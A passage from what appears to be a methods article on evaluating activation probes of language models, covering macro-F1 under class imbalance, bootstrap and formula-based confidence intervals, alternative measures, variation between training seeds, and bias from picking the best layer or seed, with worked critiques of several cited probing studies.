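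| Class mix (A/B/C) | Accuracy | Precision on C | F1 of C | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% / 17% / 1% | 0.910 | 0.372 | 0.459 | 0.720 |
| 80% / 17% / 3% | 0.903 | 0.643 | 0.621 | 0.771 |
| 73% / 17% / 10% | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.708 | 0.791 |
| One third each | 0.762 | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.759 |

The probe is the same in every row. When C falls from 3% to 1%, the probe finds 6 Cs per 1,000 examples instead of 18, but still mislabels about 10 As and Bs as C. Precision on C drops from 0.643 to 0.372, which lowers macro-F1 by five points even though accuracy rises. Macro-F1 peaks somewhere between the 3% mix and the balanced one, because the balanced mix has fewer As, so a larger share of the examples labelled A are mistakes.

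Lam and colleagues analysed a model that finds suggestions in posts. Half of the posts in its validation set were suggestions, but only 10% of those in its test set were. On the test set, the model found 77 of 87 suggestions and wrongly flagged 44 of the 746 other posts, for an F1 of 0.740. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on a set that was half suggestions, its F1 would be 0.911. The difference in class mix alone could therefore produce a 17-point gap between validation and test scores, which someone might mistake for severe overfitting.

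Opitz defines a measure as prevalence-invariant if its value stays the same when all the examples of a class are multiplied by a constant. Macro recall, the unweighted average of the class recalls, has this property, but macro-F1 does not. Researchers often choose macro-F1 because they want to treat all classes equally. It does weight the class scores equally, but each score still depends on how common the other classes are.

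Macro-F1 scores for different probes or layers are comparable when they come from the same test set, because the class mix is the same. Scores from test sets with different class mixes are comparable only after a correction. If a paper prints the full confusion matrix, a reader can multiply each true class's row by that class's share in the target mix divided by its share in the test set, then recompute the score. Opitz calls this prevalence calibration when the target mix has equal shares of every class. Macro-F1 alone is not enough to make the correction, because many different confusion matrices have the same macro-F1.

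Recall needs no such correction. Opitz also points out that class recalls can be used to estimate precision on a new, unlabeled dataset. The estimate for a class is its recall times its expected share of the new dataset, divided by the share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to it. Precision scores from the old dataset do not give recall on the new one in the same way.

All of this assumes that the examples within each class are alike in the two datasets. If one dataset has harder examples of class C, reweighting won't make the scores comparable. Opitz notes that the projection ignores such shifts. Retraining the probe on the new mix of classes would also change its error rates, since most classifiers learn to predict a rare class less often.

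Reweighting also lets a researcher reduce the noise with less labelling. If they label 90 more randomly chosen Cs and then weight class C back to its original 3%, the standard error of macro-F1 falls from 0.028 to about 0.020. The same reduction would take 1,000 more labelled examples in the natural mix. The researcher must find the extra Cs without using the probe, because a search guided by its predictions would favour the Cs that it recognises.

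### Bootstrap samples without a class

For macro-F1, as for accuracy, the bootstrap recomputes the score on resampled pairs of true and predicted labels. This is a problem when a class is so rare that some resamples contain no member of it. If a class has m members among n examples, a resample contains none of them with probability (1 − m/n)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵐ. With the 30 members of class C, this practically never happens. With 3 members in 1,000, it happens in about 5% of resamples, and with a single member, in about 37%.

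The interval can depend on how the code handles such a resample. If the resample contains predictions of the class but no true members, the class's F1 is zero. If it contains neither, F1 is 0/0 and its value depends on a convention. Opitz and Burst set it to zero. The *f1_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn also returns zero by default (its "zero_division" option), but only if the user has listed the classes explicitly. Otherwise the function averages over the classes it finds in the data, so a missing class drops out of the average. In her simulations, Anglin discarded bootstrap samples that had no positive case.

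Suppose C appears in neither the labels nor the predictions of a resample, and the F1 scores of A and B stay at 0.945 and 0.749. Macro-F1 is 0.565 if C is scored as zero, 0.847 if C is dropped, and 0.898 if "zero_division" is set to one. A 95% percentile interval cuts off 2.5% of the resamples at each end, so if 5% of them depend on the convention, it can determine one end of the interval. Discarding those resamples avoids the arbitrary value but makes the interval conditional on the class appearing. Researchers should therefore pass the full list of classes to the scoring function and report the convention and how many resamples it affected.

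Stratified resampling removes the problem by drawing separately within each true class. Every resample then has exactly 800 As, 170 Bs and 30 Cs. The two schemes answer different questions:

- Ordinary resampling estimates how much the score would vary if someone drew another 1,000 examples from the same source, with however many Cs happened to come up.
- Stratified resampling estimates how much it would vary if someone built another test set with the same number of examples from each class.

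The stratified bootstrap suits datasets built with a fixed number of examples per class, such as 500 true and 500 false statements, while the ordinary bootstrap suits a random sample of natural inputs.

In the running example, ordinary and stratified resampling give nearly the same standard error, 0.0281 and 0.0275, using the influences from the earlier table. Only about 4% of the variance comes from class counts changing between resamples, and the rest comes from which members of each class the probe gets right.

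Stratification adds no information about a rare class. If a class has 3 test examples, each resample draws 3 times from those same examples. If the probe got all of them right, recall is 1.000 in every resample. If it got one or two wrong, the bootstrap understates the spread of recall by 18%, because the factor √((m − 1)/m) that Hesterberg describes for small samples applies with m = 3, the size of the class, instead of m = 1,000, the size of the test set.

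### Two formulas called macro-F1

Two formulas are called macro-F1. One averages the class F1 scores, and the other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then computes F1 from those averages. Opitz and Burst proved that the second score is never lower than the first, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The scores are almost the same for the running example, but they can differ widely elsewhere.

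The gap between the two formulas grows as precision and recall move apart. In the 1% mix above, C has recall 0.60 and precision 0.37, and the formulas give 0.720 and 0.728. With three classes the gap can approach 0.444. It is largest when a classifier has high precision and low recall on some classes and the reverse on others, because average precision and average recall are then both moderate even though no class has a high F1.

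The two macro-F1 formulas can give substantially different scores for a weak probe on unbalanced data. Opitz and Burst generated 1,000 random two-class datasets with a 95/5 split and classified them by guessing. The averaged F1 never exceeded about 0.41, while the alternative reached about 0.56, and the typical gap was 0.13. The formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In one of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises the alternative score from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

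The alternative formula can also be undefined for a weak probe. If the probe never predicts the rare class, that class's precision is 0/0, which makes the whole score undefined. Takahashi and colleagues found that this often made it impossible to compute an interval in small samples. The averaged F1 sensibly gives such a class a score of zero.

Both formulas are still used. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines macro-F1 with the alternative formula. Opitz reports that one team in a 2023 language-processing contest tuned its system with the wrong formula because it did not know the organisers averaged precision and recall first. He also checked 42 overview papers from such contests and found that only 23.8% printed a formula for their evaluation measure. Macro-F1 was the most common measure among them.

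### How often the intervals are right

The large-sample interval for macro-F1 relies on an approximation that is least accurate when a class has few examples. Takahashi and colleagues tested it on three-class problems, drawing a million datasets for each setting and computing a 95% interval from each dataset. The table shows the share of intervals that contained the true macro-F1. In the unbalanced settings, one class has 80% of the examples and the other two have 10% each.

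| Test examples | Balanced, recall 80% in every class | Unbalanced, recall 80% / 40% / 40% | Unbalanced, recall 40% / 80% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.901 | 0.790 | 0.870 |
| 50 | 0.935 | 0.864 | 0.918 |
| 100 | 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| 500 | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| 1,000 | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.949 |

The simulated problem closest to the running example is the unbalanced one with weak recall on the rare classes. At 100 test examples, each of its rare classes has about 21 relevant examples and coverage is 0.914. At 500, each has about 105 and coverage is 0.944. Class C in the running example has 40, so the interval of 0.716 to 0.827 probably covers the true value a little less than 95% of the time, and less often than the total of 1,000 examples would suggest. This comparison is rough because the simulations did not include any class rarer than 10%.

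Anglin simulated the F1 of a single class with a prevalence of 10%, with true precision and recall each between 0.50 and 0.95. For every combination and every sample size from 30 to 500, she drew 1,000 samples and bootstrapped each one 2,000 times. With 30 to 100 examples (3 to 10 positives on average), percentile bootstrap intervals rarely reached even 0.90 coverage. With 100 to 300 examples, coverage was still often below 0.95. Her pseudo-count version, which adds one observation to each cell of the two-class confusion matrix before resampling, almost always had the intended coverage.

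Class C has about as many members as the positive class in Anglin's samples of 300, which is at the upper end of the range where the percentile bootstrap's coverage was often too low. The pseudo-count bootstrap or the Wilson-type interval is therefore a better choice for class C's F1.

Anglin tested pseudo-counts for F1 with only two classes, so extending them to macro-F1 is less straightforward. Adding one observation to each of the nine cells in the running example adds three correct predictions and six errors, which lowers macro-F1 from 0.771 to 0.759 before any resampling. With ten classes, the same rule would add 10 correct predictions and 90 errors. For several classes, it is safer to add pseudo-counts to each class's own two-class table and compute a separate interval for each class.

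Lam and colleagues compared four formula-based intervals for F1 in samples of 25 to 5,000. In small samples, the Wald interval covered the true value far too rarely and the Clopper–Pearson interval too often, while the coverage of their two Wilson-type intervals stayed near 95%. All four did well in large samples. The positive class made up 50% or 80% of the examples, so the simulations did not test rare classes directly. The variance formula suggests that the number of relevant examples is what matters.

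Yuan and Jiang propose a different correction that works for many measures. They add a small amount to the estimated variance, as if adding noise to the underlying proportions, and show that this generalises the method of adding two successes and two failures. They recommend it because it improved coverage when the estimated variance was close to zero. For class C it raises the standard error of F1 from 0.075 to 0.091. That is a large increase for a score well away from 0 and 1, so the correction may make intervals for a rare class wider than necessary.

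*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) uses exact probability distributions for F1 instead of a normal approximation. In a simulation with 20 positives among 1,000 examples, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, its interval was 0.248 wide on average and covered the true value 96.1% of the time. The four methods that Lam and colleagues compared gave widths of 0.269 to 0.299, with coverage of 97.0% to 98.5%.

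Some of this advantage arises because Hsu and colleagues hold the numbers of actual positives and negatives in the population sample fixed, as stratified resampling does. In one application, they analyze a standard screening test for Down's syndrome that detected 30 of 38 cases among 15,841 pregnancies. Their interval for its F1 is 0.054 to 0.077, about half as wide as the others. If a repeat study always had exactly 38 cases, the number detected would have a standard deviation of about 2.5. If it screened 15,841 new pregnancies and the number of cases varied too, the standard deviation would be about 5.5. The narrow interval is right for a study that recruits a set number of cases, and the wider ones for a study in which that number can vary.

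Results from real classifiers agree with the simulations. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage and width of several types of interval on 12 image-classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, with 19 trained models for each kind of task. Macro-averaged scores needed more observations than micro-averaged ones before their intervals became reliable. (With one label per example, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy.) The number of cases needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, measure and method, so any single minimum test-set size is doubtful.

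The Python library *confidenceinterval* can compute these intervals. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* used it to calculate F1 intervals with the formula by Takahashi and colleagues.

### Other measures

Several other measures address a weakness of macro-F1, but usually only one each. The table gives four measures for the running example, with standard errors from the same influence method. The last two columns show each measure's value in the other class mixes, with the probe's error rates unchanged.

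| Measure | Value | Standard error | Variance from the 40 C examples | With C at 1% | With equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.903 | 0.009 | 21% | 0.910 | 0.762 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.771 | 0.028 | 88% | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.762 | 0.032 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.702 | 0.028 | 18% | 0.699 | 0.662 |

Balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall, does not depend on how common each class is, which makes it the best single number for comparing datasets with different class mixes. It is the chance of a correct label when someone picks a class at random and then a random member of it. Any probe that guesses without looking at the input has an expected score of one divided by the number of classes. In the running example, however, the standard error of balanced accuracy is slightly larger than that of macro-F1, because the recall of C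 still rests on 30 examples and counts for a third of the score.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure what share of a rare class's predictions are false alarms. In the 1% mix, a user who acts on label C would be wrong nearly two times in three, yet balanced accuracy would not change. For a probe that raises alerts, precision at the expected prevalence matters more.

A macro average can also hide large differences in performance between classes. Opitz re-examined a 2017 tweet sentiment contest that ranked 37 systems by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had class recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%. The fifth-place system had recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight. Which system is better depends on whether a user can tolerate missing about half of one class.

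The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly the predicted and true labels go together. For several classes it is

(accuracy − e) / √( (1 − Σp²)(1 − Σq²) ),

where p and q are the shares of each class among the predictions and the true labels, and e is the sum over classes of p × q, the agreement that chance would produce. A probe that guesses at random scores about zero. In the running example it responds to class C only a little more than accuracy does. If the probe had labelled all 30 Cs as A, MCC would fall from 0.702 to 0.630, while macro-F1 would fall from 0.771 to 0.563. Someone who cares about the rare class should therefore not rely on MCC, although its reputation as a fair measure for unbalanced data might suggest otherwise. Opitz also shows that it depends on prevalence and that an extra error can occasionally raise it.

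Researchers sometimes compute MCC for each class and average the results, but this average again depends on a few examples of the rare classes. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, simulated a three-class problem in which the rarest class had 6% of the examples. Nominal 95% intervals for the average contained the true value 83.5% of the time with 50 examples and 87.2% with 100. For the formula above, coverage was 91.4% and 93.2%, and a standard transformation for correlations raised the latter two figures to about 95%.

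AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. It does not depend on prevalence or on the threshold at which the probe switches labels, so it suits studies of whether a layer separates two classes at all, but it can make a rare-class detector look better than it is in use. The screening test for Down's syndrome had an AUROC of 0.958 and an accuracy of 94.6%, but it produced 30 correct detections and 854 false alarms, which gave it a precision of 3.4% and an F1 of 0.065. A newer DNA test found all 38 cases with 9 false alarms and had an AUROC of 0.999 and an F1 of 0.894.

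Hsu and colleagues conclude that F1 separates such tests more clearly than AUROC or accuracy. This holds when screening a general population, where cases are rare. In a clinic where half the patients were affected, the gap in F1 would shrink, and the older test would score about 0.86 with the same error rates.

AUROC is also imprecise when there are few positives. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives a standard error of about 0.028 for an AUROC of 0.95 measured on 30 positives and 970 negatives, and the standard error is still about 0.028 with 9,700 negatives.

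Reporting F1, precision and recall for each class, along with the number of examples in the class and the number the probe assigned to it, avoids most of these difficulties but makes the table longer. A reader can see that the F1 of C is 0.621, with an interval from 0.470 to 0.751, and that the probe's results on A and B are much more certain. With many classes or layers, the full breakdown belongs in an appendix, and the main table can give macro-F1 with its interval and the size of the smallest class. The confusion matrix is even more useful, because a reader can use it to compute every measure in this section except AUROC, for any class mix.

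## Variation between training runs, and the effect of reporting the best one

The intervals so far treat the trained probe as fixed and describe how its score would change with other test examples. Scores also vary between training runs. The invented probe scored 0.903, but if a researcher trained it again, it might learn slightly different weights and score 0.895 or 0.911 on the same 1,000 examples. Many papers therefore repeat the training with several seeds and report a mean followed by "±". To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know what the seeds changed and whether the researchers chose the run they report.

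### What a seed changes

Penalised logistic regression run to convergence always produces the same probe, so its score changes only if the data change. The L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average logistic loss, where w is the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two different weight vectors both minimised this sum, their midpoint would give a lower one, which is a contradiction. The logistic loss is convex, so its value at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two vectors, and the penalty at the midpoint is strictly below the average of their penalties.

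Without the penalty, this guarantee can fail. If some hyperplane perfectly separates the two classes in the training data, doubling its weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum and the weights grow until training stops. Separable data are common in probing. *RAPTOR* fitted linear classifiers at 28 layers for each of six datasets and reports zero training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. Some solver runs gave convergence warnings, so the paper treats this count as a diagnostic.

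Initial weights can also persist because activations often have more dimensions than the training set has examples. Many directions in activation space are then at right angles to every training example. The loss does not depend on the weights along those directions, so ordinary gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Test examples have components in those directions, so the starting values affect the test predictions. A penalty on the weights shrinks these values towards zero.

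For these reasons, the linear probes in two recent studies depend on the seed. Both studies trained their probes with no penalty. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, made 100 passes over the data for each probe, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, made 50. Readers therefore can't conclude from the words "linear probe" in a methods section that the seed has no effect.

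Nonlinear probes depend on the seed even with a penalty. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the activations through one or more hidden layers, has a loss surface with many minima, and different starting weights can lead to different minima. The same applies to attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used the full training set for every training step, so the seeds changed only the initial weights and not the data order.

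### What "five seeds" measures

In *RAPTOR*, each of the five seeds splits the data differently into roughly 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. The probe has a penalty, so the fit is determined once the split is fixed. The reported standard deviation reflects variation in the training and test examples, and in the penalty strength and layer that the researchers chose on the validation data.

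The same "±" can measure different things depending on whether the data split changes between runs. Suppose five runs of the invented probe have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If each seed drew a new test set of 1,000 examples, test sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.94 points, leaving only about √(1.00² − 0.94²) = 0.34 points for differences in training. If all five runs used the same training and test examples, the full standard deviation would come from the initial weights and data order. More test examples would reduce the spread in the first case, but the second would require a more stable probe.

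Reblitz-Richardson varied both the data split and the probe's initial weights. To track when properties become decodable during training, the study trained probes on checkpoints taken every 1,000 steps from OLMo-2 1B, a language model with public checkpoints. One dataset has 200 pairs of sentences, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect", and the probe has to tell the moral version from the immoral one. Four seeds each assigned 160 pairs to training and 40 to testing. For three of them, the seed also set the probe's initial weights. The original run left the initial weights unseeded.

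The standard deviation over these seeds measures the combined effect of initialisation and data split, which is the quantity relevant to the study. The two effects can't be separated afterwards because no two runs share a split. Separating them would take a crossed design, such as three initialisations on each of four splits.

The study's main timing result varied considerably between seeds. The study defines the onset of a property as the first checkpoint at which average probe accuracy across layers reaches 0.70. For the moral distinction, onset came at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps in the four seeds, and the curve averaged over seeds crosses 0.70 at 5,000. The paper places this between sentiment (2,000 steps) and grammatical correctness (6,000 steps). In two of the four seeds, however, the moral distinction came after grammatical correctness, which has only a single-seed curve, so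 the order of those two properties is unresolved.

Different random splits of one dataset also overlap. If two independent splits each use 160 of 200 pairs for training, they share 128 training pairs on average. The spread across splits therefore shows how much the score depends on the split of these 200 pairs, and can understate how much the score would change with a new set of 200 pairs. Running 100 splits instead of four would narrow an interval for the average over splits, but would add no data.

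Retraining can change a probe's direction more than its accuracy, which matters when researchers use the weight vector to interpret or steer a model. *RAPTOR* retrained probes 20 times at each of 768 layers, each time leaving out a random 20% of the training and validation examples. It measured stability as the average absolute cosine similarity between the weight vectors, which is 1 if they all lie along one line. Averaged over layers, the median stability was 0.90 for probes with a tuned penalty and 0.81 for probes with a fixed one.

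Their theoretical model relates this to the size of the noise in the weights. If a probe's weight vector has a component of length α along the true direction and one of length σ perpendicular to it, two probes trained on independent samples have a cosine similarity of about α²/(α² + σ²). When α is twice σ, the similarity is about 0.8. The model assumes Gaussian data, and the 20 retrained probes shared most of their examples, so the formula explains the trend but isn't suited to predicting the measured values.

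### Turning a few runs into an interval

The earlier distinction between standard deviation and standard error applies directly to training runs. With k runs, sample standard deviation s and mean m, the 95% t-interval for the average score over all such runs is

m ± t × s/√k,

where t is the value that leaves 2.5% in each tail of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than 1.96 because s is itself an estimate, and with few runs it is often much too small. The table shows how quickly this improves with more runs. It assumes that the runs are independent and that scores are roughly normal.

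| Runs | t | Half-width of the interval | Coverage if 1.96 replaces t | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s | 81% | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 s | 86% | 0.57 s to 3.7 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s | 88% | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s | 92% | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 s | 95% | 0.88 s to 1.2 s |

For five runs of the invented probe with a mean of 0.903 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the interval for the mean is 0.891 to 0.915. A researcher who plans to train one more probe and use it needs a wider interval, because a single run varies more than an average. That interval is m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k), or 0.873 to 0.933.

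Software can also make the spread look smaller than it is. The sample standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by k − 1, but the *std* function in the Python library NumPy divides by k unless the user changes a setting. The difference is negligible with 100 runs, but with three, dividing by k gives a figure 18% too low. A nominal 95% interval calculated from that figure with the multiplier 1.96 covers the true mean about 75% of the time.

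*RAPTOR* uses a t-interval over seeds to compare its probe with xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method, on a dataset of factual statements. With random splits, the probe was 1.94 points better. When the researchers kept all statements about a subject in the same part of the split, so that the test set had only new subjects, the advantage fell to 0.01 points, with an interval of −0.59 to 0.61.

They averaged the results for six language models within each seed before computing the interval, so the interval rests on five differences rather than thirty. This was the right choice, because the six models share each split. On the new splits, their probe's accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.72 to 1.62 points for individual models and 0.75 for the six-model average. If the models had varied independently, the average's standard deviation would have been about 0.47. A split that lowers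 accuracy for one model evidently tends to lower it for several, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of this.

### Three seeds and 48 items

Lu and colleagues studied whether language models represent who does what in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving. Their benchmark has 48 items in English, Chinese and German. They scored each probe by leave-one-out cross-validation, training on 47 items and testing on the remaining one, for each item in turn. The seed doesn't change the split because every item is left out once. They trained with three seeds, chose the combination of layer and input positions with the best average score, and compared the three seeds' scores at that combination.

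These are three of their seven models.

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Printed SD | Sample SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.896 | 0.924 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 0.604 | 0.479 | 0.625 | 0.569 | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The printed standard deviations were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of runs, instead of two. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, the scores correspond to 29, 23 and 30 correct items out of 48, and dividing by two gives a standard deviation of 0.079 instead of 0.064. The standard error of the mean is then 0.046, and the 95% t-interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.77. Guessing would score 0.50, so these three runs are compatible with a probe that finds nothing or one that finds a moderate signal.

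Lu and colleagues conclude from the seed table that variation in probe training does not explain their main result, the gap between what a probe can recover and what the model answers correctly. Their conclusion is convincing for the Qwen3 models, where the gap is between 0.21 and 0.34 and the seeds differ by at most 0.084. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, the gap is 0.042, or two items, and the second seed's score of 0.479 is below the model's accuracy of 0.562, although that seed might have done better at another layer.

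They also write that both Gemma models' probe scores stay far below those of the Qwen3 and Llama models across seeds. One comparison in their table contradicts this, since the instruction-tuned Gemma model averages 0.660, higher than Llama-3.2-1B Instruct at 0.625.

The Llama-3.2-1B Instruct row has the opposite problem. Its standard deviation is zero, so the t-interval has zero width. But all three runs used the same 48 items, so repeating the training could not show how the score would change on 48 others. The Wilson interval for 30 correct out of 48 is 0.48 to 0.75. The three probes may also have made different predictions, because different sets of 30 correct items give the same accuracy.

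Comparing seeds also cannot reveal an error that every run shares. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations before a probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. For the moral sentence pairs, this noise level fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, averaged over four seeds. The study had decided in advance to accept the decline as real only if it was at least 1.0 and larger than the standard deviation across seeds at both steps (0.84 and 0.28). The drop of 2.19 easily met both conditions.

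A later control in the same paper rescaled each layer's activations to a common size before adding the noise, and the decline disappeared. The change in the raw measure had come mostly from changes in activation size. All four seeds had reproduced the decline because all four used the same unscaled activations.

### Choosing the best layer

Picking the layer with the highest test score favours lucky scores, as noted earlier. A simple calculation shows how large the bias can be.

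Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers, and each probe has a true accuracy of exactly 0.900. With 1,000 test examples, each observed score has a standard error of 0.0095. The largest of 32 independent normal values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above their mean, so the best layer would score about 0.920 on average. In practice, scores from different layers are correlated because the probes share test examples, some of which are hard at every layer. If the correlation between any two layers is 0.8, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45, and the best layer would score about 0.909. With only 200 test examples, it would score about 0.920 even with that correlation.

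The bias from reporting the best layer is largest when many layers perform about equally well. If one layer is truly several standard errors better than the rest, it will score highest in almost any sample, and its score needs almost no correction.

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu and colleagues tried five combinations of input positions at every layer and took the best leave-one-out accuracy, which is a wide search for a dataset of 48 items. For a model with 16 layers, such as Llama-3.2-1B, that is about 80 probes. If all 80 were independent and performed at chance, the best would score about 0.675 on average. The real probes are far from independent, but even 15 independent probes at chance would have an expected best score of 0.625, which is the score of Llama-3.2-1B Instruct. That model's result could therefore come from the search alone. The scores above 0.9 for the Qwen3 base model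 are far outside this range.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge this "selection optimism" and write that another experiment bounds it. To check whether probes had memorised verbs, they held out all items with a given verb and trained on the rest. They kept the layer that had done best on the full set of items, including the held-out ones. The experiment is a good test of memorisation, but its results still include the advantage from choosing the layer on the test items.

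Researchers can avoid selection bias by picking the layer with the highest validation score and then scoring that probe on separate test examples. The test examples had no influence on the choice, so the test score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen probe's accuracy. The probe's validation score is still too high and should not go in the table. *RAPTOR* chose layers this way and broke ties by taking the lowest layer.

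With another validation sample, a different layer might still score highest, and its accuracy might be lower or higher. Reblitz-Richardson found that the best layer in OLMo-3 7B, which has 32 layers, changed with the probe's seed because many layers reached almost perfect accuracy by the middle of training. The paper therefore describes the peak only as "mid-network". When layers tie, the best score is fairly stable but the best layer's number is not very informative, so a claim about where a model stores a property needs more support than the position of the maximum.

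If the data are too few for a separate validation set, nested cross-validation is an alternative. The researchers in *The Confidence Manifold* used it as a check on their choice of layer and of the number of dimensions:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run three-fold cross-validation on the other four parts and choose the layer and dimension with the best result.
3. Train a probe with that choice on the four parts and score it on the part set aside.
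4. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the scores.

The search may pick a different layer for each outer part, so the average describes the whole procedure, including the search. The researchers report a selection bias in AUROC of +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another, and call it negligible. Selection should push scores in only one direction, so at least one of these figures must be mostly noise. They are about the size of the ±0.02 the paper gives for each model's score. The check rules out a large bias for these two models but can't measure a small one.

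### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* contains the most detailed treatment of seed selection in a probing study. The team at Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and scored each probe by a weighted average of its error rates on several datasets, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

They measured the benefit of keeping the seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100 by comparing it with the seed whose validation loss was the median. Choosing the best seed lowered test loss by 0.008 on average across probe types, with a median reduction of 0.003. The mean is larger because a few types gained much more than the others. Changing the probe type lowered test loss more, from 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens to 0.025 for the best type, using the median seed for each. This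 0.039 reduction is 13 times the median gain from seed selection (the ratio the paper gives) and about five times the mean gain.

The team recommend working on the type of probe before searching over seeds, but still training several seeds because performance varies between them. This fits their results, although they identified the best type by its test loss, which may slightly overstate its advantage.

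When validation loss predicts test loss poorly, a seed search yields a small gain, and the final score is almost as unpredictable as that of a single run. Suppose that across seeds the two losses are roughly normal with correlation ρ. The seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100 then has a test loss that averages 2.51ρ standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation of this test loss is √(1 − ρ² + 0.18ρ²) times that of a random seed. With ρ = 0.3, the search lowers test loss by 0.75 standard deviations on average, and the standard deviation is 96% of a random seed's. With ρ = 0.9, it lowers test loss by 2.26 standard deviations, and the standard deviation falls to 58%.

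The Gemini team deliberately made their test data differ from their validation data, which probably lowered the correlation. They note that the best seed on the test set is often much better than the one they chose and suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap. Some of the gap would remain even then, because the best of 100 test scores is partly the result of luck on the test set.

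Resampling the 100 seeds with replacement does not give a usable interval for the chosen seed's test loss. In this method, each resample selects the seed with the best validation loss and records its test loss. The original best seed appears in 63% of resamples and is selected every time it appears. The second-best seed is selected 23% of the time, the third 9% and the fourth 3%. Nearly all the recorded values are therefore the test losses of four seeds, and the ends of the interval are two of those numbers. Training more seeds would not help, because the best seed's share stays close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

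The team used a smoothed bootstrap instead. For each type of probe:

1. Record the validation loss and test loss of each seed as a pair, leaving out runs that failed to train.
2. Convert each test loss t to log(t/(1 − t)), so that the smoothing cannot produce a loss below 0 or above 1.
3. Fit a kernel density estimate to the pairs. This places a small two-dimensional bell curve on each pair and averages the curves into one smooth distribution.
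4. Draw as many synthetic pairs from this distribution as there were seeds.
5. Choose the synthetic pair with the lowest validation loss, convert its test value back, and record it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 20,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded losses.

Drawing from the smooth distribution means picking a real seed and adding random noise to both of its losses. The winning pair of losses then differs slightly each time, so the recorded losses no longer pile up on a few values.

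The result depends on how much noise the method adds. The team set the amount with Scott's rule, a standard formula that for 100 points in two dimensions makes each bell curve 0.46 times as wide as the spread of the data. The best run always comes from the low end of the validation losses, where there are few real seeds, so the width of the curves largely determines the estimated distribution there. Repeating the calculation with half and twice the width would be a useful check. If the interval changes much, it depends more on the smoothing than on the seeds.

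Some of the team's error bars extend far below the reported loss but barely above it. The team explains that the seed they chose had a higher test loss than the procedure typically produces, near the 95th percentile of the bootstrap distribution. The interval describes how another search over 100 new seeds might turn out, so it doesn't give a range of plausible test losses for the particular probe they kept.

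### Comparing methods after a search

The team also used these simulated searches to compare types of probe, estimating how often the best of 100 seeds for one type would have a lower test loss than the best of 100 for another. The three leading candidates were an attention probe that averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average (2.64% test error in the main table), a variant that combines the tokens differently at test time (2.50%), and a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system (2.53%).

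The windowed probe has the highest test error of the three on those point estimates. In the simulated searches, though, it beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and the variant 48% of the time, so the ranking is close to chance. The team still chose the windowed probe for further experiments because the variant had much wider error bars.

The advantage over older designs was much clearer. The windowed probe beat both linear baselines in every simulated search and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. The paper states that all three leading candidates significantly outperform every baseline, but the evidence is weaker for the variant against the ordinary attention probe. Its figure in the table is only "> 0.91", while every other comparison has 0.95 or more.

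These frequencies account only for the choice of seeds. Every simulated search uses test losses from the same test examples, so a frequency of 1.0 doesn't rule out a different result on new data. The language models' error bars reflect only the finite size of the test set. The team computed them with the weighted form of the Wald formula, squaring each dataset's weight and multiplying by p̂(1 − p̂)/n. The datasets with the most weight have error rates below 1%, where Wald intervals are least reliable.

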